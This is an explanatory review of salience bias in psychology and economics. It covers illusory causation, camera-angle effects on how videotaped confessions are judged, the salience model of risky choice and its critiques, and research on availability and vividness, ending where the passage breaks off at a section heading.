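# Salience bias: why vivid, prominent risks crowd out quieter ones

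## What salience is and how it sways judgments of cause

Salience bias is the tendency to give information more weight than its relevance warrants because it stands out. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, at first in judgments of who steered a conversation or who was responsible for what happened. Economists later used it to explain puzzling choices by shoppers and investors. It also comes up in debates about risk, where some people worry that a few striking dangers draw attention away from common or gradual ones.

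In *Salience*, a research review for economists, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021) define salience as the property of a stimulus that draws attention "bottom up", meaning automatically, whether or not the person wants to pay attention. They attribute it to contrast, surprise and prominence.

Contrast is a difference from the surroundings. At a party where every other man wears a black tuxedo, a red jacket catches the eye even of people who aren't looking for it. Treisman and Gelade measured the effect in 1980 with letters. People found a red T among blue Ls quickly, and adding more blue Ls hardly slowed them down. When the display mixed blue Ts with red Ls, so neither color nor shape alone identified the red T, people had to check the letters one by one.

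Something is surprising when it differs from what we expect. People opening a door don't normally think about the knob, but one that is colder than usual draws their attention to their hand. They notice the difference only because they remember the usual temperature, so Bordalo and colleagues treat surprise as a contrast between a stimulus and the memories it evokes.

Prominence, by contrast, comes from outside the stimulus, either from its position or from how recently or often people have encountered it. After a conversation about whether families are having fewer children, people notice babies all over the street, even though there are no more than before. Advertising works the same way when repetition makes a product easy for shoppers to recall.

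Salience differs from vividness, which is a quality of the information itself, and from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Unlike bottom-up attention, top-down attention follows a person's goals. A parent in a crowded playground, for example, keeps track of one child and ignores the rest. Either kind of attention can override the other. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), many people who were counting ball throws failed to notice a gorilla. Conversely, people searching a picture for a target do worse when an experimenter adds a single red object to a field of green ones, even though the red object is irrelevant to the task.

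### When extra weight is a mistake

Giving more weight to what stands out is often sensible. Someone who quickly notices a barking dog can get out of its way, and a person who attended only to their current goal would miss dangers unrelated to it. The extra weight becomes an error when what stands out differs from what matters to the judgment. Bordalo and colleagues describe a traveler who sees the price of bottled water at an airport for the first time. The price is so surprising that the traveler overlooks the benefit of drinking and stays thirsty. Even true information can mislead in this way, as a salesman who points out that a smartphone can break may sell the buyer an overpriced insurance policy.

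It is hard to prove that a particular judgment contains this error, because the salient answer may be correct. The loudest person in a meeting, for example, may really have the most influence. Researchers therefore need a case where the salient feature clearly has no bearing on the answer. One way to create such a case is to change the observer's position while keeping the event the same.

### Influence and the seat one happens to have

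In 1975, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske seated observers at different places around two people having a casual conversation. Each observer then rated how much causal influence each speaker had exerted on the exchange. Observers gave more credit to whichever speaker they had been facing. They had all watched the same conversation, so nothing the speakers did can explain a difference that follows the seating. Psychologists call this illusory causation, which means crediting a person or thing with more causal influence merely because it is more noticeable. *Attributional Complexity and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (2005), by Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues, calls Taylor and Fiske's study the first systematic demonstration of the effect in the social domain.

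In 1978 Taylor and Fiske argued that people hardly think about causes in most everyday situations. Because these situations are routine and little is at stake, people name the most salient plausible cause and move on. They weigh the evidence carefully mainly when something pushes them to, as the instructions in a psychology experiment often do. This explanation, which became known as the "top of the head" account, challenged the leading theory of the time, Harold Kelley's. Kelley's theory held that people work out causes somewhat as a statistician would, by asking whether other people react the same way, whether this person reacts the same way to other things, and whether the reaction recurs.

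If that is right, the effect should shrink when people think harder. Smith and Miller (1979), in *Salience and the Cognitive Mediation of Attribution*, tested this prediction on 84 students. The students read sixteen short descriptions of events in which salience depended on word order, such as "The turnips at dinner disgust Penny" or a version with Penny first. Further sentences gave Kelley's kind of evidence, such as that the turnips disgust almost everybody and that most other vegetables do not disgust Penny. One group just rated how far the person and the object had each caused the event. Another group first had to write down several possible explanations, consider them all and pick the best. This group produced 3.1 explanations on average, but the extra thought made no detectable difference to the salience effect. A delay before the questions made the effect larger.

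The effect of salience was persistent but small. On a score that subtracts the object's rating from the person's, switching the word order moved the average from 1.32 to 2.03, while switching the evidence moved it from −1.74 to 5.08, nearly ten times as far. People who had good evidence used it, though salience also influenced their judgments. Word order makes something stand out much less than seeing a face across the table does, so the ratio may not hold for scenes that people watch.

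### Looking, remembering or registering

If haste doesn't explain why a better view of someone makes them seem more influential, something else must. The simplest explanation is that people spend more time watching the person they face, which is probably true but doesn't imply that this person caused more. Early theorists proposed that observers also remember more of what the salient person did, and rely on those memories when asked about influence.

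Fiske, Kenny and Taylor (1982), in *Structural models for the mediation of salience effects on attribution*, tested two versions of the memory explanation in two experiments. The first version is that people remember more visual detail of any kind about a salient person, and the second is that they remember more of the details they take as signs of causal influence. An ordinary analysis of variance, which compares group averages, supported the first version. But group averages can show that salience raises both visual memory and causal ratings without showing that one leads to the other. Structural models, which estimate each link in a proposed chain, made the first version implausible but not the second. Fiske and colleagues concluded that salient events first draw more attention, and that stored information that seems causally relevant then shapes the judgment.

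Lassiter and four co-workers put the origin even earlier. In *Illusory causation* (2002), they reported four studies testing whether people register salient information differently from the start. An observer has to divide a continuous stream of talk and gesture into separate meaningful actions before remembering or weighing any of it. The results supported the idea that a person's literal point of view affects this step. The difference in registration then affects the judgment of who influenced whom.

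*Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) pointed out that that evidence was only correlational. Observers with a different vantage point both perceived and judged the scene differently, but this does not establish that the change in perception caused the change in judgment. The paper presented three further experiments, in which the researchers interfered with perception directly, as evidence that the bias does begin in perception.

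The registration and memory explanations can both be true, since people will probably remember in a slanted way whatever they register in a slanted way, but they suggest different remedies. People whose memory is slanted might correct for it by thinking back over what the other person did. This won't help if they registered the scene in a slanted way to begin with, because even careful reasoning will then rely on slanted information. Slanted registration would also explain why Smith and Miller's students gained nothing from their extra thought.

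### The camera in the interrogation room

Studies of filmed confessions provide the best evidence on whether people can correct the bias. American courts may use a confession only if the suspect gave it voluntarily, so a judge or jury must decide whether the suspect chose to confess or was pressured into it by the interrogator. This is much like the judgment Taylor and Fiske asked for, about how much influence each of two people had in a conversation.

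Many reformers hoped that video would settle such disputes. Barry Scheck, co-founder of the Innocence Project, which uses DNA evidence to free wrongly convicted prisoners, said in 2000 that with videotapes "there's no dispute later". Lassiter, Geers and colleagues (2001) quote Scheck in *Videotaped Confessions*, but point out that police in the United States and many other countries usually place the camera behind the interrogator and aim it at the suspect. The jury therefore sees the suspect's face and very little of the person applying the pressure.

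Lassiter and Irvine (1986), in *Videotaped Confessions*, ran the first test, with 24 students and a mock confession filmed from three angles. Viewers judged the confession least coerced when the camera faced the suspect, more so when it showed both people equally, and most when it faced the detective. A follow-up in 1992 found the same bias with confessions to rape, drug trafficking and burglary. In that study, people who watched the suspect-focused tape also thought the confession more voluntary than did people who heard it on audiotape or read a transcript.

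The 2005 study by Lassiter and colleagues used a confession that many experts regard as coerced. A court had convicted Bradley Page, a college student, of the manslaughter of his girlfriend, Bibi Lee, largely because of that confession. The interrogators had falsely told Page that someone had seen him near the grave and that his fingerprints were on the murder weapon. They then asked him to close his eyes and imagine how he might have killed her if he had. Page retracted the story he told them two hours later, when he learned that the police considered it a confession. For the experiment, actors re-created about half an hour of the interrogation, and two cameras filmed the same performance, one showing the suspect from the front with only part of the detective's head and a shoulder visible, and the other showing both men from the side.

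Ninety-one students played the part of jurors, and each watched one of the two tapes. The results were as follows.

| Judgment | Camera on the suspect | Both shown equally |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 96% | 83% |
| Confession voluntary | 64% | 45% |

Both differences were statistically significant. In another group of 64 students, those who saw the suspect-focused tape also recommended harsher sentences, 7.46 compared with 6.58 on a nine-point scale.

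The camera angle worsened a problem that already existed, so the better angle only partly fixes it. Even with both men in view, 83% of viewers voted guilty (right-hand column) while only 45% thought the confession voluntary, so more than a third must have convicted a man on a confession they believed was forced.

The researchers also gave the students a 28-item questionnaire on attributional complexity, the habit of looking for intricate explanations of behavior, and expected high scorers to be less swayed by the camera angle. The results gave no sign of this. When the camera focused on the suspect, "voluntary" judgments rose from 52% to 85% among high scorers and from 35% to 46% among low scorers. With only 20 to 27 people in each cell, the difference between those two increases could easily be chance.

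Other attempts to remove the bias had already failed. In *Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (2001), Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues told about half of their 63 participants that they would have to justify their judgments in person to a local judge. These participants believed it and wrote down the details of the appointments the experimenter booked for them. They processed the confession more carefully and thoroughly than the others, but the camera angle still swayed them. In other experiments, neither group deliberation nor an explicit warning about the bias shrank the effect. In *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* (2002), Lassiter, Geers and colleagues showed mock jurors a realistic filmed trial, and the judge's instructions did not cancel the camera's influence on their verdicts.

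Showing the suspect and interrogator equally did help, bringing viewers' judgments close to those of people who had only audio or a transcript. This also answers the objection that the suspect-focused tape might simply give a better view of the truth. If it did, viewers of the equal-focus tape, who could also see the suspect's body and gestures, should not have reached about the same judgments as people who saw nothing.

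Most of the experiments are small, but they are persuasive because the result recurs across about a dozen studies. Lassiter, Ware and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of the Camera Perspective Bias in Authentic Videotaped Interrogations*, later found the bias with genuine police recordings as well. Lassiter worked on all of these camera studies, though, so replications by unconnected groups would strengthen the case.

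### People with a stake in the matter

*Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* (1983) reports a contrary result from two experiments. A total of 146 undergraduates watched a two-person discussion in which one speaker was visually more prominent. The first experiment varied whether the issue under discussion would affect the viewer personally, and the second compared people who already differed in how much they cared about it. The ratings of highly involved viewers followed the arguments, whichever speaker stood out. Less involved viewers responded off the top of their heads, as Taylor and Fiske had described.

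The bias therefore has a limit, and it is puzzling that the prospect of meeting a judge did not overcome it. One plausible reason is that accountability motivates people to be careful but gives them nothing specific to look for, while a person with a stake in an issue already listens for particular arguments. Top-down attention then has a definite target and can resist the pull of the more visible speaker. This is a guess, since no experiment here compared the two directly. Earlier attempts by Taylor and others to weaken the effect by making events more interesting had achieved little.

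Involvement is also a doubtful remedy. The researchers expected involved viewers to shift their attention toward arguments that fitted their existing attitudes, which may replace one bias with another. Courts also can't use it, because they try to keep people with a personal stake in the case off the jury.

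## How salient outcomes distort choices between risks

A homeowner deciding whether to buy fire insurance compares a modest, certain payment with a tiny chance of losing the house, and the possible loss is hard to put out of mind. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012) built a mathematical model of this effect in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* to explain why the same people pay too much for lottery tickets, which add risk, and for insurance, which removes it. In their model, people take a risk when its upside stands out and avoid it when its downside does.

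The standard economic account, expected utility theory, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The salience model replaces the probability with a decision weight, which is how much the outcome counts in the choice. This weight can differ from the probability even when the person knows the probability exactly, so someone may believe that a fire has a 1% chance and still choose as if it were more likely.

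### From contrast to decision weight

The calculation starts with a list of the ways things could turn out, which economists call states of the world. With insurance there are two, a loss and no loss. For each state, the model scores the contrast between what the person would get from each option. It then ranks the states by score and shifts decision weight toward those at the top.

Two main rules govern the scores. Under the first, ordering, a state is more salient when the gap between its payoffs is wider, so $0 against $100 stands out more than $40 against $60. Under the second, diminishing sensitivity, the same gap is less salient when both amounts are larger. A $10 difference is obvious between $10 and $20 but hardly noticeable between $1,010 and $1,020. Losses work like gains with the signs reversed.

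Many formulas satisfy these rules. The one Bordalo and colleagues use for illustration, with *x* and *y* as the two payoffs in a state, is:

salience = |*x* − *y*| / (|*x*| + |*y*| + *θ*)

The constant *θ* is a positive number that matters most when the payoffs are small. Without it, any comparison between a nonzero payoff and zero would score exactly 1, because the fraction's numerator and denominator would be equal. Losing $10 rather than nothing would then stand out as much as losing $1,000 rather than nothing, which breaks the ordering rule. Both comparisons would also score higher than any comparison between two nonzero losses.

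The weights come from a second constant, *δ*, between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each state's probability by *δ* once for the most salient state, twice for the next, and so on, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

decision weight = probability × *δ*^rank / (sum of the same product over all states)

When *δ* is 1, the weights equal the probabilities. As *δ* approaches 0, the person considers only the most salient state.

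The example below uses *θ* = 10 and *δ* = 0.7. A person faces two separate risks, each with an expected loss of $10, and can insure fully against either one for $10. To isolate the effect of salience, we assume that losing $1,000 is exactly a hundred times as bad as losing $10, though real buyers may have good reason to pay extra to avoid a large loss.

| Risk | State | Uninsured | Insured | Salience | Probability | Decision weight |
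|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, large | Loss | −$1,000 | −$10 | 0.97 | 1% | 1.4% |
| Rare, large | No loss | $0 | −$10 | 0.50 | 99% | 98.6% |
| Common, small | Loss | −$20 | −$10 | 0.25 | 50% | 41% |
| Common, small | No loss | $0 | −$10 | 0.50 | 50% | 59% |

The two risks cost the same on average, but the person insures only against the rare one. With the rare risk, the loss is the more salient outcome, so its weight rises to about 1.4% and going uninsured feels like losing $14.20. With the common risk, paying nothing is more salient, so the weight on the loss falls to about 41% and going uninsured feels like losing $8.20.

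The distortion is proportionally larger for the rare loss, whose weight grows by 42% while the weight on the common loss shrinks by 18%. This follows from the formula, in which *δ* doesn't depend on probability. A likely outcome already has most of the weight, so it can't gain much more.

However, the result in the table holds only if *θ* is above about 0.2. Bordalo and colleagues suggest *δ* of about 0.7 and *θ* of about 0.1 as rough values that fit their experiments. With *θ* at 0.1, the rare loss scores 0.98 and the no-loss state 0.99, so the ranking flips and the person turns the policy down. The model can therefore explain why people buy too much insurance, but whether it predicts this for a given policy depends on *θ*, which nobody has measured well.

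### The same odds with different payoffs

The model's main competitor is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It also replaces probabilities with decision weights and gives small probabilities too much weight. But its weights come from the probabilities, while in the salience model an unlikely outcome gets extra weight only if its payoff stands out from the alternative's.

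Bordalo and colleagues tested this with 35 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with the same average payoff, collecting at least 70 responses to each. One choice was between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid $400 with a 5% chance and nothing otherwise. Another was between a sure $2,100 and a gamble that paid $2,480 with a 5% chance and $2,080 otherwise. Both gambles had a 5% chance of paying $380 more than the sure amount and a 95% chance of paying $20 less. Yet 80% of people took the sure $20, while 65% chose the gamble over the sure $2,100.

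The salience formula gives this pattern. Getting nothing instead of $20 stands out much more than getting $2,080 instead of $2,100, so with the larger amounts, attention goes to the possible gain. Prospect theory can fit the same answers only if the value people place on extra money falls off very steeply, and the authors argue that the usual estimates are not steep enough. The money was imaginary, though, and people may gamble more freely with $2,080 when it isn't real.

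### Turning the Allais paradox off

A sharper test uses a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, the first choice is between $2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the sure money. The second choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Most people then choose the gamble on $2,500.

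The second choice differs from the first only in that both options replace a 66% chance of $2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing. Under expected utility theory, a change that is identical for both options shouldn't affect which is better. Prospect theory attributes the switch to how people weigh the extra 1% chance of nothing. They give it a lot of weight when it makes a certain gain uncertain, but very little when it raises the chance of nothing from 66% to 67%.

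The salience model compares what the options pay in each state. In the first choice, the most salient state is the one where the gambler gets nothing and the cautious person gets $2,400. In the second, people presumably treat the options as separate draws, so either could win while the other loses. The most salient combination is then $2,500 against nothing, which favors the riskier option. With *δ* at 0.7, the model predicts both choices correctly, but the first only narrowly, because that prediction holds only if *δ* is below 0.73.

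The two theories disagree about what happens if a single draw decides both options:

| Chance | 1% | 33% | 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier option pays | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Safer option pays | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Each option has the same odds as before, so prospect theory, which values each option separately, predicts no change. But no state now pays $2,500 under one option and nothing under the other. The most salient state is now the one in the 1% column, as in the first choice, so the salience model predicts that people will choose the safer option both times.

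The paper's *Online Appendix* reports results from two groups of 75 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. When the options were separate draws, 46% of one group and 49% of the other chose the riskier one. When the same people saw the version with a single draw, those shares fell to 30% and 22%. In another test, people made both of Allais's choices in single-draw form, and 80% answered consistently. Nobody's pay depended on the lotteries, but the experimenters found the same pattern when they described the draw in words or replaced it with movements in the stock market.

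### Salience or the number of columns?

Changing from separate draws to a single draw also changes how often each payoff appears in the table. The table for separate draws has four columns, and the $2,500 prize appears in two of them. In the single-draw table it appears once, while the safer option's $2,400 appears twice. People may give more weight to a payoff because it is printed more often, which psychologists and economists call event-splitting. If they do, they will shift toward the safer option whether or not they compare payoffs within a column.

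Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting*, separated the two explanations in an experiment with 296 students in Beijing, who received real money for one randomly chosen decision. For about half the students, the number of columns changed along with the correlation, as in the earlier experiments. The others always saw five columns, with each payoff divided up in the same way. The researchers measured how often students showed Allais's pattern, minus how often they showed the reverse.

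In the first group, moving from a single draw to separate draws made the pattern much more common for all three sets of payoffs. With the columns held fixed, the pattern rose by 11 percentage points for a scaled-down version of the classic payoffs, did not change detectably for the second set, and fell by 14 points for the third. Across all three sets, the average effect of correlation was about zero, while event-splitting added an average of 34 points.

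A second test also failed to support the salience model. It used pairs of lotteries with the same average and spread, in which one lottery had an unusually good outcome and the other an unusually bad one. The model predicts that people will choose the lottery with the good outcome more often when the two lotteries' payoffs move in opposite directions, because that outcome is then more salient. But in the pairs where the predicted effect was largest, people chose that lottery 51% of the time when the payoffs moved in opposite directions and 53% of the time when they moved together.

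This is a serious problem for the Allais evidence. It also affects later experiments that varied correlation, including those in *Risk and Rationality*, which gave 283 people choices of this kind. In 1993 Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden had already found that event-splitting explained much of the apparent support for regret theory, which holds that people choose partly to avoid wishing they had picked the other option. For choices between two options, regret theory and salience theory make closely related predictions.

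Splitting a column in two clearly changes people's choices, but the 2012 model predicts that it makes no difference. The specific claim that people compare payoffs state by state therefore fails. The broader idea of salience may still hold, since printing a payoff twice arguably makes it more prominent.

Other evidence doesn't depend on correlation. In *Testing for Salience Effects in Choices Under Risk*, Nielsen, Sebald and Sørensen (2025) asked people to divide money between a safe and a risky investment. They varied how large the ratio between the payoffs appeared without changing the real consequences. Most theories predict no effect, but people's choices shifted as a smoothed version of the salience model predicts.

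People often choose a safe bet over a risky one and yet ask for more money to part with the risky one. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with a 97% chance of $4 and a 31% chance of $16. When people who chose the safer bet priced each bet on its own, they asked for an average of $4.60 for the safer bet and $5.20 for the riskier one. People compare a bet on its own with having nothing, so the $16 stands out. When they priced a bet right after comparing the two, the averages were $4.30 and $4.10, in line with their choices. The answers were noisy, since the average of $4.60 for the safer bet was more than the $4 it could pay. In another version, where people compared the bets without choosing between them, they still priced the riskier one somewhat higher. Comparing the bets seems to shrink the discrepancy but doesn't reliably remove it.

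### After a hurricane

Outside the laboratory, nobody lists the possible states for people, and many never come to mind. A disaster brings some of them to mind. In a later review, Bordalo and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Olivier Dessaint and Adrien Matray of companies near areas hit by hurricanes. Managers sharply increased cash reserves and expressed more concern about hurricanes, although the risk to their companies had not changed. The reserves returned to normal as time passed. Households similarly rush to buy flood insurance after a flood, and that effect also fades.

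The fading suggests that managers were reacting to salience, because a manager who had learned something new about hurricanes would have no reason to forget it a year or two later. Individual buyers of health insurance behave similarly. Purchases jump on days with heavy air pollution, and many people cancel once the air clears.

These cases support the general claim that people overreact to whatever risk has their attention. They provide little evidence for or against the contrast formula, because a hurricane in the next county reminds managers of a possibility they had been ignoring but doesn't change the payoffs.

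### Jumps, ranges and limited thought

The 2012 model uses ranks, so a tiny change in a payoff can reverse the order of two states and make the weights jump. Krzysztof Kontek showed in 2016 that some gambles then have no certainty equivalent, meaning no sure amount seems exactly as good as the gamble.

With the constants from the insurance illustration, a person facing a 35% chance of losing $20 finds the loss slightly more salient than the no-loss state when insurance costs $6.18, so going uninsured feels like losing $8.70. At $6.19, the no-loss state becomes more salient, and going uninsured feels like losing $5.47. The person therefore buys at the first price and refuses at the second, and no price in between leaves them indifferent, which is presumably not how real people behave.

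Bordalo and colleagues had already proposed fixing this in the 2012 paper by letting the weights vary smoothly with the salience scores instead of the ranks. They kept the ranks because the algebra is simpler, and they say none of their results depend on the jumps. This seems a sufficient answer, especially since Nielsen and colleagues found support for a smooth version.

A deeper disagreement is whether contrast makes people give a feature more weight or less. Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl proposed in 2013 that people give too much weight to whichever feature varies most among the options, which is close to the salience model. Benjamin Bushong and colleagues proposed the opposite in 2021, that a wide range makes any given difference look smaller. In their model, ten dollars matters less to a shopper looking at prices from $50 to $500 than to one looking at prices from $50 to $70. Experiments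 have supported both views.

The results of one experiment fit two different explanations, which shows how hard it is to decide between them. Alireza Soltani and colleagues showed people a safe lottery, a risky one, and a third with the same chance of winning as the risky one but a bigger prize. When they then removed the third lottery, people became more likely to choose the safe one. Soltani and colleagues concluded that the big prize had stretched the scale people used to judge the lotteries, so the risky lottery's advantage looked smaller. In their review, Bordalo and colleagues reply that people remembered the big prize and therefore found the risky lottery's prize less surprising.

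However, this reply makes the salience model harder to test. Diminishing sensitivity already lets the model shrink differences between large amounts, and adding memory gives it another way to do so. The more ways a theory has to produce the same effect, the less a successful prediction supports it. Specifying in advance which memories people will bring to a choice would make the model easier to test.

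Falk Lieder and colleagues argued in 2014 that the extra weight people give to extreme outcomes may not be a mistake, because it could come from an efficient use of limited thought. Suppose someone judges a risk by imagining a few ways it might turn out. If they imagine five at random, they will miss a 1% catastrophe 95% of the time and so behave as if it didn't exist. Statisticians handle the same problem with importance sampling, which draws consequential cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Someone who thought this way would imagine disasters more often than they happen, but might still make better decisions on average.

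Bordalo and colleagues doubt that bottom-up attention gives the best result in every decision, and say it remains to be seen whether this approach can account for contrast, surprise and prominence together. The efficiency argument is most convincing when people have to imagine the possible outcomes themselves. It applies less well to a simple lottery whose odds and payoffs are printed on the page, because there is nothing to sample. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about telling people to disregard extreme outcomes, since they might do so entirely.

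### When a reminder goes too far

Reminding people of a risk or cost they overlook also makes it salient, which can push other considerations out of mind. Economists often judge a reminder by how much it changes behavior, assuming that people had forgotten something and now take it properly into account. Bordalo and colleagues point out that this works only if the reminder does nothing except fill a gap in memory.

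One example is a $4 sales tax that shoppers tend to forget. A shopper who is told about the tax should treat the item as costing $4 more. But if the total comes as a surprise, the shopper may overreact, like a traveler who balks at the price of airport water, and pass up an item that is worth the full price. A researcher who measured only the drop in sales would record a large improvement in shoppers' decisions, even if some of them had overreacted in this way.

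In the insurance illustration, a person who has forgotten the 1% chance of losing $1,000 will pay nothing to insure against it. Once reminded, they will pay up to $14.20 for a policy worth $10. The reminder brings their valuation closer to the policy's true worth, and they are better off for it if the price is below $10. But a seller who charges $12 can use the same accurate reminder to sell them a policy that costs more than it is worth.

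Specific reminders may be especially prone to this. In a 2014 study by Dean Karlan and colleagues, a general reminder to save raised savings a little, while reminders of a particular future goal raised them more. The specific reminders may have reminded people of something they had overlooked, or they may have drawn too much attention to a single use for the money. Bordalo and colleagues suggest repeating a reminder and tracking how people respond. If the response is strong at first and weakens as the message becomes familiar, part of the initial response was a reaction to surprise.

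## How salience differs from vividness and availability

Suppose a driver passes a car lying on its roof beside the highway. The car is salient because it catches the driver's eye among cars that are the right way up. It is also vivid, since the driver can easily picture being trapped inside. A week later, someone asks the driver how common serious crashes are on that road. The driver uses the availability heuristic, judging by how easily a crash comes to mind, and guesses too high.

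Salience, vividness and availability can follow one another, but each can also occur alone. A broken lamp in a row of lit streetlights stands out, but it gives a driver little to imagine and is easy to forget. In a book of crash survivors' stories, every chapter may be vivid while none stands out. Words that start with K come to mind more easily than words with K as their third letter, though they are no more striking and no easier to picture.

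Evidence that salience, vividness or availability affects judgment is therefore not evidence that the other two do. The evidence for vividness is much weaker than the evidence for salience or availability.

### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) described the heuristic as a shortcut for hard questions about frequency and probability. Someone estimating the local divorce rate, for example, might think of divorces among their acquaintances. The shortcut often works because common things are usually easier to recall, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes recall easy.

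Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 well-known names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. One group wrote down as many names as they could recall. On average they remembered 12.3 of the famous people but only 8.4 of the others. A separate group of 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

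People make a similar mistake about the letter K. A typical English text has about twice as many words with K in third place as words that start with K, counting only words of at least three letters. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about K and four other consonants that are more common in third place, and 105 of the people thought that most of the five letters were more common at the start.

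People can sense how easy a search will be without carrying it out. In another of the studies, 42 people had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make in two minutes from a set of nine letters. Across 16 problems, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the number of words people produced.

Unlike the decision weights in the salience model, availability changes what someone believes about the odds.

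### How much people recall and how easy it feels

People in the famous-names study may have noticed how easily the famous names came to mind, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed, or they may have recalled more of them and judged by that number. Shelley Taylor pointed out in 1982 that the second explanation would make the heuristic rather trivial, since people always judge by what comes to mind.

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the two by making people recall more examples with greater difficulty. They asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, or 6 or 12 when they had behaved unassertively. Most people can think of six quite easily but struggle to get past ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness, with these averages on a ten-point scale:

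| Examples requested | Assertive behavior | Unassertive behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The students who described 12 assertive acts rated themselves as less assertive than those who described six, presumably because they thought an assertive person wouldn't find the task so hard. Students who struggled to list 12 unassertive acts likewise concluded that they must be fairly assertive. If the students had judged by the number of examples, those who described 12 assertive acts should have felt the most assertive.

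This first experiment was small and the result fell just short of statistical significance, but Schwarz and colleagues found the same pattern with another 158 students. In a third experiment, students listened to music that supposedly made certain memories easier to recall. When the music could explain why the task felt easy or hard, the pattern reversed. Students who had listed 12 assertive acts rated themselves more assertive (4.8 on a nine-point scale) than those who had listed six (3.9). They had apparently stopped treating the ease of the task as information about themselves.

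Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) applied the same idea to how people judge their own memory. Someone who tries to recall many events may decide that their memory is poor, despite recalling more than a person who tried to recall only a few.

In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson pooled 263 studies of this kind and found a medium-sized effect on average, which in psychology usually means a difference of around half a standard deviation. But they also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results more often than null ones. Correcting for it could shrink the effect by up to a third.

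The feeling of ease accounted for only about a third to a half of the total effect, even in experiments that closely followed the original design. The rest may arise, for instance, because people who have to list many examples also think of more counterexamples, or because people are more confident in examples that came easily.

Researchers have used the same method to change how vulnerable to health risks people feel. A leaflet that asks readers to think of ten ways they might catch an infection could worry them less than one that asks for three, because more examples make a danger seem more common only while they still come to mind easily.

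Schwarz and colleagues point out that an event may be easy to recall because it was salient or vivid, and that people err when they take this ease as a sign that the event is frequent. It is not clear, though, how often vividness leads to this error.

### The search for a vividness effect

*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) credits the usual definition of vividness to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. In 1980 they described vivid information as emotionally interesting, concrete, easy to picture, and close to the person in time, space or sensory experience. They also described it as likely to attract attention, which may be one reason people confuse vividness with salience. Salience depends on contrast with the surroundings, so a broken streetlight attracts attention only because the others work. Vividness depends on the information itself,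 and a survivor's story keeps its detail and emotion wherever someone reads it.

Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all". Nisbett and Ross had expected vivid information to have more influence than dull information, and Kisielius and Sternthal noted in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984) that many advertisers agree.

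Taylor and Thompson thought the design of the experiments might be responsible. In a typical vividness experiment, one group gets a vivid message, another gets a dull version, and neither has anything else to attend to. In a salience experiment, such as the one with observers seated around a conversation, two things compete for the same person's attention at once. Vivid messages might have an advantage in everyday life, where they compete for attention, but not in a laboratory, where everyone reads what the experimenter hands them.

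Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly tested this explanation in 1993 with recorded messages. They told some listeners to pay attention and let others attend to whatever they liked. If the explanation were right, the vivid version of a message would have persuaded the second group more than the dull version, but it persuaded them less. To the researchers' surprise, a second experiment had the same result. Frey and Eagly suggested that the vivid wording had made listeners imagine things that had little to do with the argument.

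In *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, Smith and Shaffer (2000) proposed that vivid details help a message when they fit its point and can hurt it when they don't. One of their messages argued that airlines should not publicize terrorist threats, because publicity would give "these foaming martyrs" what they wanted. Smith and Shaffer point out that a listener who pictures such a person will probably want to hear about the threat.

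In one experiment, 45 students read about the dangers of smoking, drinking and overeating. The dull version said that alcohol slows people's reactions and so makes accidents more likely. One vivid version used images that fit the message, such as "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", while the other used images that didn't, such as reactions slowed "to a snail's pace". Students who read the version with fitting images later recalled an average of 6.5 arguments. Those who read the other vivid version recalled 4.2, the same as those who read the dull one, even though they rated their text as more vivid than the dull version.

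With about 15 students in each group, this evidence is suggestive at best. Blondé and Girandola later compared 31 experiments on attitudes and found no sign that vividness worked better when the vivid details fitted the argument. A good fit may help people remember a message without making them agree with it.

Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, offered another explanation for the mixed results. They argued that vividness affects which thoughts are available when a person makes a judgment, and that the outcome depends on whether those thoughts are favorable. A vivid cruise advertisement might remind one reader of warm evenings and another of seasickness. Their 1984 experiments supported this idea, and it would explain why the average effect is often close to zero. But because the theory allows vividness to help, hurt or do nothing, it is useful for prediction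 only if someone can tell in advance which thoughts a message will bring up.

In 1988, Rebecca Collins, Taylor and two colleagues suggested that the widely believed persuasive effect of vivid messages is partly an illusion. In two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. Someone choosing between two advertisements by asking which seems more persuasive would therefore tend to pick the vivid one, whether or not it works better.

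However, these experiments don't rule out a real effect. The one Blondé and Girandola could include in their analysis had only 33 participants. Its estimate was slightly negative, at −0.11 standard deviations, but the margin of error runs from about −0.8 to 0.6, so the true effect could be sizable in either direction.

### Whether memory carries the effect

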